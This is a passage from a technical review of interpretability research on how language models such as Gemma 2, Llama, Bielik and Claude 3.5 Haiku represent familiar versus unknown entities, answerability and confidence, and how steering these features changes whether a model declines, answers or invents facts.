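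To find a direction, they used sparse principal component analysis. The ordinary version of this method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using any labels. The sparse version also sets many of the coordinates in each direction to zero. (An SAE is sparse in a different sense, because it describes each activation with only a few of its features.) After compressing the activations in this way, Ardoin and colleagues averaged the two groups, took the difference and converted it back into a direction in the original space:

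$$v = \pi^{\dagger}\left(\bar z_{\text{invented}} - \bar z_{\text{real}}\right),$$

where $\bar z$ is a group's average in the compressed space and $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the conversion back. Labels enter only at this late stage, so the method works only if the difference between real and invented entities is among the main ways in which the activations vary.

They tested generality by fitting the compression and a simple classifier on one category and applying both to the other seven. Training on celebrities gave 95.8% accuracy on the other categories, training on culture gave 94.6%, and training on proteins gave 93.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Airports gave only 74.3% and medicine 51.2%. The medical questions contain the signal, since a classifier trained on the other categories classified them with 92.5% accuracy. But the largest variations in the activations within the medical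 set probably reflected something other than this signal.

The result also held in two Qwen2.5 models, though there training on the airport questions worked poorly and training on the medical ones worked well. In Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention mechanism, only the protein questions gave a direction that worked well on the other question sets, with 82% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the uncompressed activations did better, with 61% to 89% accuracy, so the compression had lost part of the signal.

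Another experiment kept the same celebrity names but changed the training questions. With requests for a biography or a date of birth, accuracy on the other categories was between 89.6% and 94.2%. With "What is the last letter of this name?" it fell to 50.3%, and with a question about rhyme to 47.8%. Ardoin and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects how the model responds to a request for facts, and not only whether it knows the name. That may be right, since the last token of the prompt can carry information about the whole question. But the medical questions also produced chance results although the signal was present, so the model may still have distinguished unfamiliar names while the compression picked up other differences between the spelling questions.

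The classifier separates questions about real things from questions about invented ones. Despite the study's title, this is not the same as detecting confabulation, because Llama sometimes answered questions about invented things correctly by replying that no such film or book exists.

### Is it recall, familiarity or odd spelling?

Names that a model can recall facts about tend to be common in its training text, and common names also tend to be easy to predict. For example, the token "James" is almost certain to follow "LeBron", while the end of an obscure name is hard to guess. Ferrando and colleagues therefore checked whether their features only measure how predictable a token is. On ordinary web text, they correlated each feature's strength with the probability the model assigned to the token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity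 feature. No correlation in the other two models was above 0.062. They took this as evidence that predictability alone does not explain the features.

For the known-entity feature, the evidence is weaker than it looks. A feature that rarely fires can have only a small correlation with a quantity that varies on every token. If the feature is simply on or off, and is on for a share $q$ of tokens, then

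$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{on}} - \mu_{\text{off}}}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{on}}$ and $\mu_{\text{off}}$ are the average token probabilities when it is on and off, and $\sigma$ is their overall standard deviation. With $q = 0.006$, the square root is about 0.077. A correlation of 0.067 then means that token probabilities are almost 0.9 standard deviations higher where the feature fires. This is only an approximation, because the real calculation used the feature's strength, but it suggests that the known-entity feature does favour predictable tokens. A feature for recognised names would do so as well, so the test cannot tell the two explanations apart. The zero for the unknown-entity feature is better evidence, although Ferrando and colleagues note that the tokens it fires on are somewhat less predictable than average.

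Adding a third group of names, real but obscure, separates familiarity from odd spelling more cleanly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) does this with four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model. The study covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each type has 42 famous names, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 obscure real ones, such as lower-league athletes or small villages, and 42 invented ones that follow the patterns of Polish names. Each prompt is a short question such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." The study takes its measurements at the last token of the question, not the last token of the name, which makes them less sensitive to unusual spelling.

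Brzezinka's measurements do not involve dictionary features. They capture how widely a layer's activity is spread over its MLP neurons. If $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 0.1 if ten neurons share it equally. The second measure is the entropy of the same shares, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is higher when the activity is more spread out. Neither measure needs labelled examples, but the study uses labels to choose which layer and which measure to report. The table gives the better AUROC of the two measures for athletes, along with the AUROC from counting the tokens in each name.

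| Bielik model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Token count, famous vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0.681 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 0.681 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.612 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 0.612 |

Choosing the best of many layers raises the score that chance can produce. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of the famous and invented athletes and repeated the whole selection, 5% of the shuffles scored above roughly 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the model. The real scores for telling famous names from invented ones are far higher.

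Name length does not explain the results either. For writers and musicians, token count separates famous from invented names no better than guessing (0.50 to 0.51), but the activity measures still reach 0.95 to 0.98. The comparison between famous and obscure names is the best evidence that these measures track familiarity, because it includes no invented names. For athletes in the two larger models, token count gives only 0.518 on this comparison, while the activity measures give 1.000 and 0.971.

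Spelling may still contribute to the signal. The scores in the third column are above chance in all four models, from 0.699 in the smallest to 0.824 in the 7B model. They should be near chance if the signal were only familiarity and the obscure athletes were as unfamiliar as the invented ones. The models may be detecting something artificial in the invented names, or they may have seen a few of the obscure athletes in training.

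Invented names are still a reasonable substitute for rare ones in studies of a model's answers. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 terms and names with no exact match in a text collection of over 2 trillion tokens. Based on models' tendency to decline to answer, they conclude that non-existent concepts can serve as a proxy for rare real ones. However, the wording of the question mattered. Six widely used models wrongly treated a non-existent concept as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it exists, and in 33.4% when asked what it means.

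Brzezinka also ran the Bielik study's questions on two of Google's Gemma 4 models, which are not specialised in Polish. This helps show whether the signal depends on a name's general fame or on the particular model's exposure to it. The famous athletes and musicians were mostly known only in Poland, and in these two categories the activity measures separated famous from invented names with scores of only 0.66 to 0.87. The Gemma models also answered very few questions about the famous athletes correctly. For cities and writers, the separation was as good as in Bielik.

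Familiarity also comes in degrees. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) collected 1,200 real Polish names in ten bands of popularity, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented names of similar token length. Brzezinka then trained a linear probe to separate the most popular names from the invented ones. In Bielik 11B, the probe's scores for the real names had a rank correlation of 0.57 with popularity (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). In the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was at most 0.11.

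The difference seems to come from training on Polish text. Further training on Polish raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, with the architecture unchanged. The separation score does not measure degree, so it would not show this kind of gradation.

### Knowing a name without knowing the fact

A model can know a lot about a person and still lack the fact that a question asks for. For this reason, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, criticise classifying whole entities as known or unknown. They tested Gemma 2 2B on 3,669 players, films, cities and songs, and for 1,865 of them the model did well on at least one fact and badly on another. There were this many mixed cases even though the standard for knowing a fact was lenient, since the correct tokens mostly had to be among the model's top 500 predictions.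 Under Ferrando and colleagues' rule, a film counts as known if the model gets its genre and release date right, even if it names the wrong director.

The Bielik models show the gap most clearly. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another language model judge them. The separation of famous from invented names was already close to perfect in the smallest model, but the number of athletes with five fully correct answers grew with size:

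| Bielik model | Strict judge, of 42 | More lenient judge, of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

Strict judging makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the judge could mark an answer wrong for being cut off by the length limit. The smallest model scored zero on these athletes, but it often identified the person correctly and then added a championship the athlete never won. Some of the names might therefore still count as known under a two-fact rule.

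Within the famous group, the signals were much worse at predicting which athletes the model would describe correctly. A linear probe reached 0.929 on the 11B model under the more lenient judge, but the model's answers were wrong for only nine athletes in that comparison. On the 1.5B model, in the comparison with the most even split of right and wrong answers, a probe scored 0.584, below its 0.677 on shuffled labels. In the larger follow-up, however, Brzezinka found that familiarity still helped to predict wrong answers in Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B after accounting for a name's popularity and type.

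Errors that draw on real knowledge of the subject are the hardest for this kind of signal to detect. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong ties to, when he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates these errors from guesses about unfamiliar people, such as a birthplace for "Brenda Johnston". Such guesses produce distinct activations in the model. When the false answer rests on a real association, however, the model processes the subject much as it does for a correct answer. On these errors, detectors based on internal activity scored an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.69 on LLaMA.

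## How do these features lead a model to answer, decline or invent?

Known-entity and unknown-entity features fire before the model starts its reply, so they could influence whether it answers, invents a fact or declines for lack of information (a knowledge refusal). To test this, researchers have changed these features in open models such as Gemma 2. They have also traced how similar features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

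### Steering Gemma 2 towards refusal

Ferrando and colleagues turned the attributes in their dataset into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information". They steered the model by adding a multiple of one feature's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

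Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. Raising the unknown-entity feature made it refuse nearly all of them, whether they were about players, films, cities or songs. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though it changed individual replies. For example, the model declined a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown without steering, but invented an answer when the known-entity feature was raised. As a control, the researchers also steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

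The researchers used validation questions to choose a multiple between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. A smaller multiple also worked on at least one question. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered "Berlin, Germany" without the added vector. It began to decline at a multiple of 200, where the added vector was roughly as long as the residual-stream vector. At 500, within the chosen range, it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player, although the dataset lists basketball players. At still higher multiples, some replies began with stray characters or ignored the question.

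Ferrando and colleagues also tested the unknown-entity direction without adding an unusually large activation. They orthogonalized the chat model's weights so that no block could write along the direction, and refusals fell sharply. This suggests that the model normally uses the direction when it refuses. However, the edit applies to every layer and token, so it also removes anything else the model represents along that direction. The random-feature control covered only steering, so it doesn't show how many refusals would disappear after orthogonalizing an arbitrary direction.

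The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already refused most questions about unknown entities, so the researchers also tested it on known ones. Raising its unknown-entity feature increased refusals and orthogonalization reduced them, but raising its known-entity feature did not reduce them.

### Why features from the base model affect the chat model

These features come from the base version of Gemma 2, but developers use later fine-tuning to teach a model to decline questions. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions fine-tuning data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucinations.

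Fine-tuning probably connected refusal to a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that the base model already made, perhaps because the distinction helps to predict text. This explanation is simpler than one in which fine-tuning built a new mechanism for spotting unfamiliar names, because there would then be no particular reason for a direction from the base model to control refusals in the chat model. The orthogonalization result is stronger evidence than the steering result, because it shows that the chat model's own refusals depend on a direction already present in the base model. The evidence is still indirect, since the researchers did not track the connection as it formed during training.

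### Less attention to the name

The entity features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather a name at its last token, and later heads then copy attributes from there to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ferrando and colleagues located the later heads with activation patching, which copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how far the output moves towards the first prompt's output. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

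An attention head decides how much to take from each earlier token by comparing a query vector $q$ from the current position with a key vector $k$ from each available position. In the standard form, the weight that the last position $t$ gives to the name at position $s$ is

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{h})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{h})},$$

where $h$ is the length of the vectors. The key $k_s$ depends on the residual stream at the name, so a feature there can make the name more or less prominent to every later head.

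The heads that fetch attributes give more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature lowered this weight even for known names, and raising the known-entity feature increased it for unknown ones. These tests used a steering strength of 100 in the Gemma models, at most a quarter of that used in the refusal experiment. The table shows how many of ten random features the entity feature significantly outperformed in a test on 100 prompts.

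| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The exception is the top unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B, though the second-ranked one in that model beat nine of the ten random features.

Lower attention to a name could explain why a model fails to retrieve a fact it has stored, but not why it then declines to answer instead of guessing. Greater attention to an unknown name may even help the model invent an answer, by giving it more of what the name suggests, such as a nationality.

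The features also slightly affect how the model answers questions about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", varying the name and type of entity, and measured the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). The unmodified model favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Raising the unknown-entity feature on known names moved the model towards "No", and raising the known-entity feature on unknown names moved it slightly further towards "Yes".

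### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

These experiments change one feature and observe the outcome, but they leave most of the steps in between unexplained. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced more of these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to build attribution graphs, which map how features raise or lower one another's activation on a single prompt.

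One prompt asks Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude does not recognise the name, and in the usual chat format it apologises and says it can find no record of such a sports figure. Without the chat format, the same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Since the name and the weights are the same in both cases, the chat format seems to introduce something that prevents the guess.

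The graph for the start of the apology contains two competing pathways. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it towards "I apologize" and wins. Elsewhere, these features fire when the assistant questions the premise of a request or says that it has too little information. On this prompt they have two main sources of input:

- **The chat format.** Features that fire on nearly any conversation between a user and the assistant activate them directly, so they seem to be on by default.
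- **The unfamiliar name.** A group of "unknown name" features also activates them. The input to this group comes from the individual tokens of the name and from a feature for first names in general, which suggests that the model treats any name as unfamiliar until other features indicate otherwise.

When the prompt names Michael Jordan instead of Michael Batkin, Claude answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The Jordan features also promote "basketball", as does a general pathway that promotes the names of sports in response to the word "sport". This pathway may help explain Claude's guess about an unknown person when nothing blocks it.

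The researchers tested this account by changing the features in the original model. When they raised the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin prompt, Claude stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Other results fit this account less well. Activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Claude refuse, so those features can contribute to a refusal but not cause one alone. To get interesting effects, Lindsey and colleagues also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' ordinary strengths. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

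Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the successful cases. Their study therefore shows that such a circuit exists on these prompts, but not how many of the model's refusals it explains. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they could not have revealed the change in attention that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

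### A familiar name and a missing fact

The same circuit may explain how the model can hallucinate when it recognises a name. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude said it could not confidently name a paper.

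On the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the features that promote refusal. As expected, raising the known-answer features made Claude invent a paper for Batson, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline the question about Karpathy.

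A simplified formula shows how this can happen. Let $b$ be the push towards refusal from the chat format, $u$ the push from an unfamiliar name, and $k$ the suppression from known-entity and known-answer features. The strength of the "can't answer" group is then

$$c = \max(0,\; b + u - k).$$

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Question about | $b$ | $u$ | $k$ | $c$ | Likely reply |
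|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | declines |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | correct answer |
| A paper by Josh Batson | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | invented answer |

If a familiar name is enough to raise $k$, the model no longer refuses, whether or not it can recall a paper. It must then produce a title, and it picks a plausible one. Lindsey and colleagues therefore leave open whether Claude has any deeper awareness of what it knows or only guesses, from how familiar the name is, that it will be able to answer.

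Features of this kind can also make a model decline a question it can answer. *Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example in which a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Claude replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly without that instruction or when told to act as a graduate student. Features for children and for role-playing as a child increased the activity of "I don't know" features. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also contributed, but it did not cause a refusal when Claude was playing the graduate student. This informal result, from a single graph, suggests that an active "I don't know" feature may reflect the character the model is playing, even when the model has the answer.

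### Testing the features at their ordinary strengths

In both Gemma and Claude, the clearest effects came from changes well outside the features' usual range. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the features in Gemma 2 2B have the same influence at the strengths they reach on real questions. They reproduced the original finding that steering with the published unknown-entity feature strongly raised the rate of knowledge refusals, but setting the same feature to values within its natural range barely changed the rate.

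In another test, they paired each question about a known entity with a similar question about an unknown one, then copied the feature's value from the second into the first. Let $R_{\text{known}}$ and $R_{\text{unknown}}$ be the shares of the two kinds of question that the unmodified model declines, and $R_{\text{copied}}$ the share of known-entity questions that it declines after the copying. The feature then reproduces this fraction of the natural difference:

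$$\frac{R_{\text{copied}} - R_{\text{known}}}{R_{\text{unknown}} - R_{\text{known}}}.$$

Che and Li found that both published features reproduce a small share of the difference between how often a model declines questions about known and unknown entities. To see how this share is calculated, suppose a model declines 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of those about unknown ones. If copying the feature's value raises the rate for known entities to 15%, the feature reproduces $5/50$, or a tenth, of the difference. Their method can detect an effect, since a separately fitted refusal direction did influence the model at natural values.

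These results are compatible with the orthogonalization experiment. Che and Li changed one value at the name's last token, whereas orthogonalization prevents every layer from using the direction on every token. The model may spread information about familiarity over many features and positions, so no single feature has much influence at its normal strength. Ferrando and colleagues also steered at the tokens that close the user's message, where steering may affect the reply more directly.

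Directions built from the average difference between known and unknown entities had different effects in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value for an unknown entity reproduced much of the difference in refusals, but removing it from questions about unknown entities had little effect, which could happen if other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the value had a stronger effect than copying it.

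### Is refusal the default in other models?

Several groups have rebuilt the attribution-graph method for open models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reported that these versions, when used on models such as Gemma 2 2B, reproduce many of the original findings. Their examples involve two-step reasoning, grammar, spelling and comparing numbers. They also note that reconstruction error often prevents researchers from following the important pathways.

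Evidence from other methods suggests that the default varies between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3 1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. The model declined only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mention a year. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that this model tries to answer by default and that a recent date apparently prompts it to refuse. A search of 32,768 features found several linked to refusal but no general feature for wrong answers. But the dictionary explained only about half of the variance in the activations, so it could have missed one.

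Kazei then used a linear probe to find a refusal direction and steered the model along it with a single push just before the reply. The table gives the results for 30 questions in each group. Push sizes are relative to the length of the activation vector, and negative values are pushes away from refusal.

| Original reply | Outcome measured | Push of −1.2 | No push | Push of +0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
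| Wrong | Begins like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong | Is a refusal overall | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is a refusal overall | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Is a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Is still correct | 93% | 100% | 57% |

The push towards refusal nearly always made the reply open with words such as "As of", but in most cases where the model had originally answered wrongly, it still went on to attempt an answer. A single feature that promotes the word "as" changed the first token to a refusal opening in all 30 wrong cases, with a push about half as long as the activation vector. Writing the opening for the model, without changing its activations, led to the same proportion of complete refusals, about one in three. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins, and the rest depends largely on that beginning and on what the model can recall.

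In Gemma 2 2B, a strong push along the model's own refusal direction turned 87% of wrong answers into complete refusals. A push about a third as long as the activation turned 30% of them into complete refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for two random directions. Without any push, Llama 3.2 3B declined 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei describes Gemma, Llama and Claude as models that refuse by default. This seems too strong for Gemma 2 2B, since the unmodified model refused only some of the questions about unknown entities in Ferrando and colleagues' test.

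Studies also disagree about whether recognising an unfamiliar name and declining to answer use the same direction. Of the twelve models in Brzezinka's study of graded familiarity, only Gemma 4 12B declined questions without intervention. Moving its activations along a familiarity direction in one layer raised the refusal rate for questions about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and moving them the other way lowered the rate for unknown entities from 73% to 0%.

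By contrast, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the direction that best detects invented entities barely affects refusal in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Detection was perfect (AUROC of 1) from layer 5 onward. A separate direction, about 80 degrees from the first, controlled refusal but was a weak detector. Steering along the detection direction made fabrication worse, which the study attributes to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the output. Rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60%.

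Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers obtain a familiarity direction. Brzezinka's main measurements come from the last token of the question, where the model may already be preparing its reply. Gemma 4 12B declines questions about unknown entities much more often than questions about known ones, so a direction that separates the two groups there could also capture the upcoming refusal. Some of Brzezinka's results suggest that familiarity and refusal are partly separate. Among well-known athletes, the model mostly declined questions about the less familiar ones, and a measure of familiarity predicted these refusals with an AUROC of 0.955. Among obscure and invented athletes, familiarity predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, although activations in later layers still predicted them well.

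## Are there features for uncertainty about a particular fact?

The known-entity and unknown-entity features respond to names, so they are poorly suited to detecting uncertainty about a single fact on a familiar subject. Questions that should be answered from a passage in the prompt pose a different problem. If the passage reports an arrest without giving the location, a model asked where it happened has no memorized answer and must detect that the passage omits the location.

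Ordinary writing about uncertainty makes either kind of signal harder to find. *SharedSAE* (2026), which uses one dictionary for several language models, lists a feature labelled "epistemic hedging". The feature responds to a sentence saying that Egyptian records were "perhaps" more accurate than farming required, and to another saying that tourists' interest "may be" the key to saving Namibia's elephants. These sentences express the writer's uncertainty, and the model may not be uncertain about either claim.

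### The "unknown" feature in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that activate differently before right and wrong answers. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, and discarded every question it declined to answer. The model declined almost all questions about basketball players, so the study was left with only films, cities and songs.

They recorded the residual stream in layer 13 of 18, at the word "model" in the chat template, which comes after the question and just before the answer. They then ranked the features by t-statistic and chose the one whose lowest score across entity types was highest.

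Ferrando and colleagues found that this feature separated right answers from wrong ones on the test questions with an AUROC of 0.732. Its F1 was 0.72. Flagging every answer as wrong would give the same F1 if 56% of the answers were wrong. Features in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B showed a similar separation.

The researchers call it the "unknown" feature because the web text that activates it most strongly describes missing information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation, a game whose platforms are "TBA", a patient whose condition "was not disclosed" and a shooting "for reasons unknown". The feature also promotes words related to the unknown.

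In all of these passages, the writer reports that some information is missing. The model may use the same representation when it lacks information itself, which would make this a feature for its own uncertainty. But the feature could also represent a reply the model might give, such as "that information is not available". Discarding the refusals leaves in questions that the model nearly refused, which are probably harder than average. The type of question could matter too. If the feature is more active for questions about a city's elevation than for questions about its country, it will predict errors even if it does not respond to uncertainty about any particular city.

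Comparing two kinds of question could show whether a feature tracks the topic or the model's own uncertainty. A model can be quite confident that nobody has identified Jack the Ripper, so a question about his identity involves an unknown fact but little uncertainty in the model. The running time of an obscure film is on record, but the model may be very uncertain about it. A feature for the model's own uncertainty should fire mainly on the film question. Ferrando and colleagues did not make this comparison or steer with the feature to see whether the answers changed.

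*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a causal test, though without dictionary features. Steering along a confidence direction at the token just after an answer strongly raised or lowered the model's stated confidence. Steering at the following token had no effect, which suggests that the model had already stored an estimate beside its answer. The test concerns stated confidence, which may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

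### Questions that the supplied text cannot answer

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched for features of answerability, meaning whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2,000 for the search, 1,800 for testing | The passage does not contain the answer |
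| IDK | 484 | A very short passage omits the detail |
| BoolQ | 2,000 for training, 2,000 for testing | A yes/no question comes with the passage from a similar item |
| Equation | 2,000 | The final sum uses a letter with no given value |
| Celebrity | 600 | The question asks the age of a person with a randomly generated name |

Heindrich and colleagues used dictionaries from *Gemma Scope* with about 131,000 features each, for layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They recorded the features at the last token of each SQuAD prompt, fitted a separate classifier to each feature, and chose the best features by cross-validation. For comparison, they trained an ordinary linear probe on the same examples.

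Their main results use each feature's value before the threshold that sets weak activations to zero. Each classifier is then a linear probe whose direction comes from the dictionary, so only a scale and an offset are fitted. Using the values after the threshold gave fewer relevant features but similar overall results.

In layer 31, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with about 0.9 for the linear probe. The probe had an advantage because it could fit thousands of weights to the task. Neither method was sensitive to five rewordings of the prompt, but both were erratic on the other datasets:

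- **Equation:** several features and the probe did well in layer 31, but much worse in layer 20.
- **IDK:** a few of the top features matched the probe.
- **Celebrity:** a few features did fairly well in layer 31, while the probe did badly. In layer 20, both methods did badly except for one feature that beat chance.
- **BoolQ:** the features found on SQuAD did badly.

Searching on BoolQ and testing on the other datasets mostly gave worse results. The probe's accuracy on new datasets also depended heavily on which SQuAD examples it was trained on, even though probes trained on different samples had very similar directions.

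The researchers then searched each dataset separately and always found a feature with over 80% accuracy. This is unlikely to be chance, because the best of 131,000 unrelated features would reach only about 55% on 2,000 examples, or 60% on the 484 in IDK. The good features for BoolQ, Equation and Celebrity were ones that the SQuAD search had missed.

Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on other datasets. The features had low cosine similarity with the linear probes and even lower similarity with one another. Larger groups of features were closer to the probes. Heindrich and colleagues take this as weak evidence that a probe's direction may be a mixture of several more general features.

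They blame the results partly on how SAEs are trained and partly on feature splitting, where a dictionary divides a broad concept among several narrower features. The model may also have no single concept of answerability. The Celebrity questions test whether it recognises a name, and it could solve the Equation questions by checking whether a letter appeared earlier. A good dictionary might well use different features for these tasks.

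Questions about passages, however, do seem to share a common signal. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and four datasets, including SQuAD. They calculated difference-of-means directions at many layers and positions, added each to the model's activations, and kept the direction that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

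The direction caught about 83% of unanswerable questions on the dataset it was derived from, slightly fewer than a trained classifier. On new datasets its detection rate fell by 7.4%, while the classifier's fell by 30.2%. When the threshold was reset for each new dataset, the direction performed within 2.6% of one derived from that dataset. Heindrich and colleagues kept the SQuAD threshold, so the poor transfer they found may be partly due to a badly placed threshold.

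The direction performs worse when questions are unanswerable for reasons other than a missing passage. With new thresholds, it scored an F1 of 71% to 79% on a dataset that includes subjective and philosophical questions, but only 59% to 62% on questions with false premises. It may also partly represent the upcoming reply, because adding enough of it made the models abstain on 95% of answerable questions, almost as often as on unanswerable ones. But the direction also detected more unanswerable questions than the models declined without steering, so it contains some information not reflected in their replies.

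### Features that regulate the spread of the output

A third approach starts from the model's output, which is the probability it assigns to each candidate for the next token. The entropy of these probabilities, the same measure that Brzezinka applied to neuron activity, is higher when they are more spread out. For example, it is 1.39 for four candidates at 0.25 each, but 0.17 when one is at 0.97 and the other three are at 0.01.

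In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a pair of features in Gemma 2 2B whose combined activity correlates strongly with this entropy. Both are dense, which the study defines as firing on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers had suspected that dense features were artefacts of training. But when Sun and colleagues removed the space that dense features span and trained a new SAE on the remaining activity, almost no dense features appeared, so they seem to reflect something in the model. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a feature's strength cannot be negative and a dictionary therefore needs two features to represent both directions along a line.

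The entropy pair is in the model's final layer and lies largely in directions that have little direct effect on the choice of token. To see how it can still affect the probabilities, suppose that a matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual-stream vector $x$ into a score for every token, after a step called RMSNorm has divided $x$ by its overall size:

$$z(x) = W_U\,\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)} .$$

Now add a vector $n$ that $W_U$ almost ignores, so that $W_U n \approx 0$. The numerator contributes the same scores as before, but the divisor changes:

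$$z(x+n) \approx \frac{\text{RMS}(x)}{\text{RMS}(x+n)}\; z(x).$$

If $n$ makes the vector twice as large, every score halves. For two candidate tokens with scores of 4 and 2, the probability of the first falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The order of the candidates stays the same, but the prediction becomes less confident.

Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the pair's direction. Entropy fell, and the change was much larger than for 50 random control features. When they held the RMSNorm divisor fixed, most of the effect disappeared, as the formula predicts. Removing some other features in the same part of the space had little effect on entropy.

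*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) had earlier found single neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA 2 7B that act in the same way. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium, which cut entropy by over 3% but changed the model's average prediction error by only 0.1%. Removing them from a version of the model without the normalisation step had no effect.

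This is good evidence that models have a mechanism for adjusting confidence, but the mechanism applies to every kind of text. For example, entropy is high after "She bought a" because many words could follow, even though no fact is in doubt. The mechanism also appears to be separate from name recognition, since Ferrando and colleagues found no substantial correlation between their entity features and next-token entropy. This is weak evidence, though, because the entity features fire rarely.

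### Being unsure and being wrong

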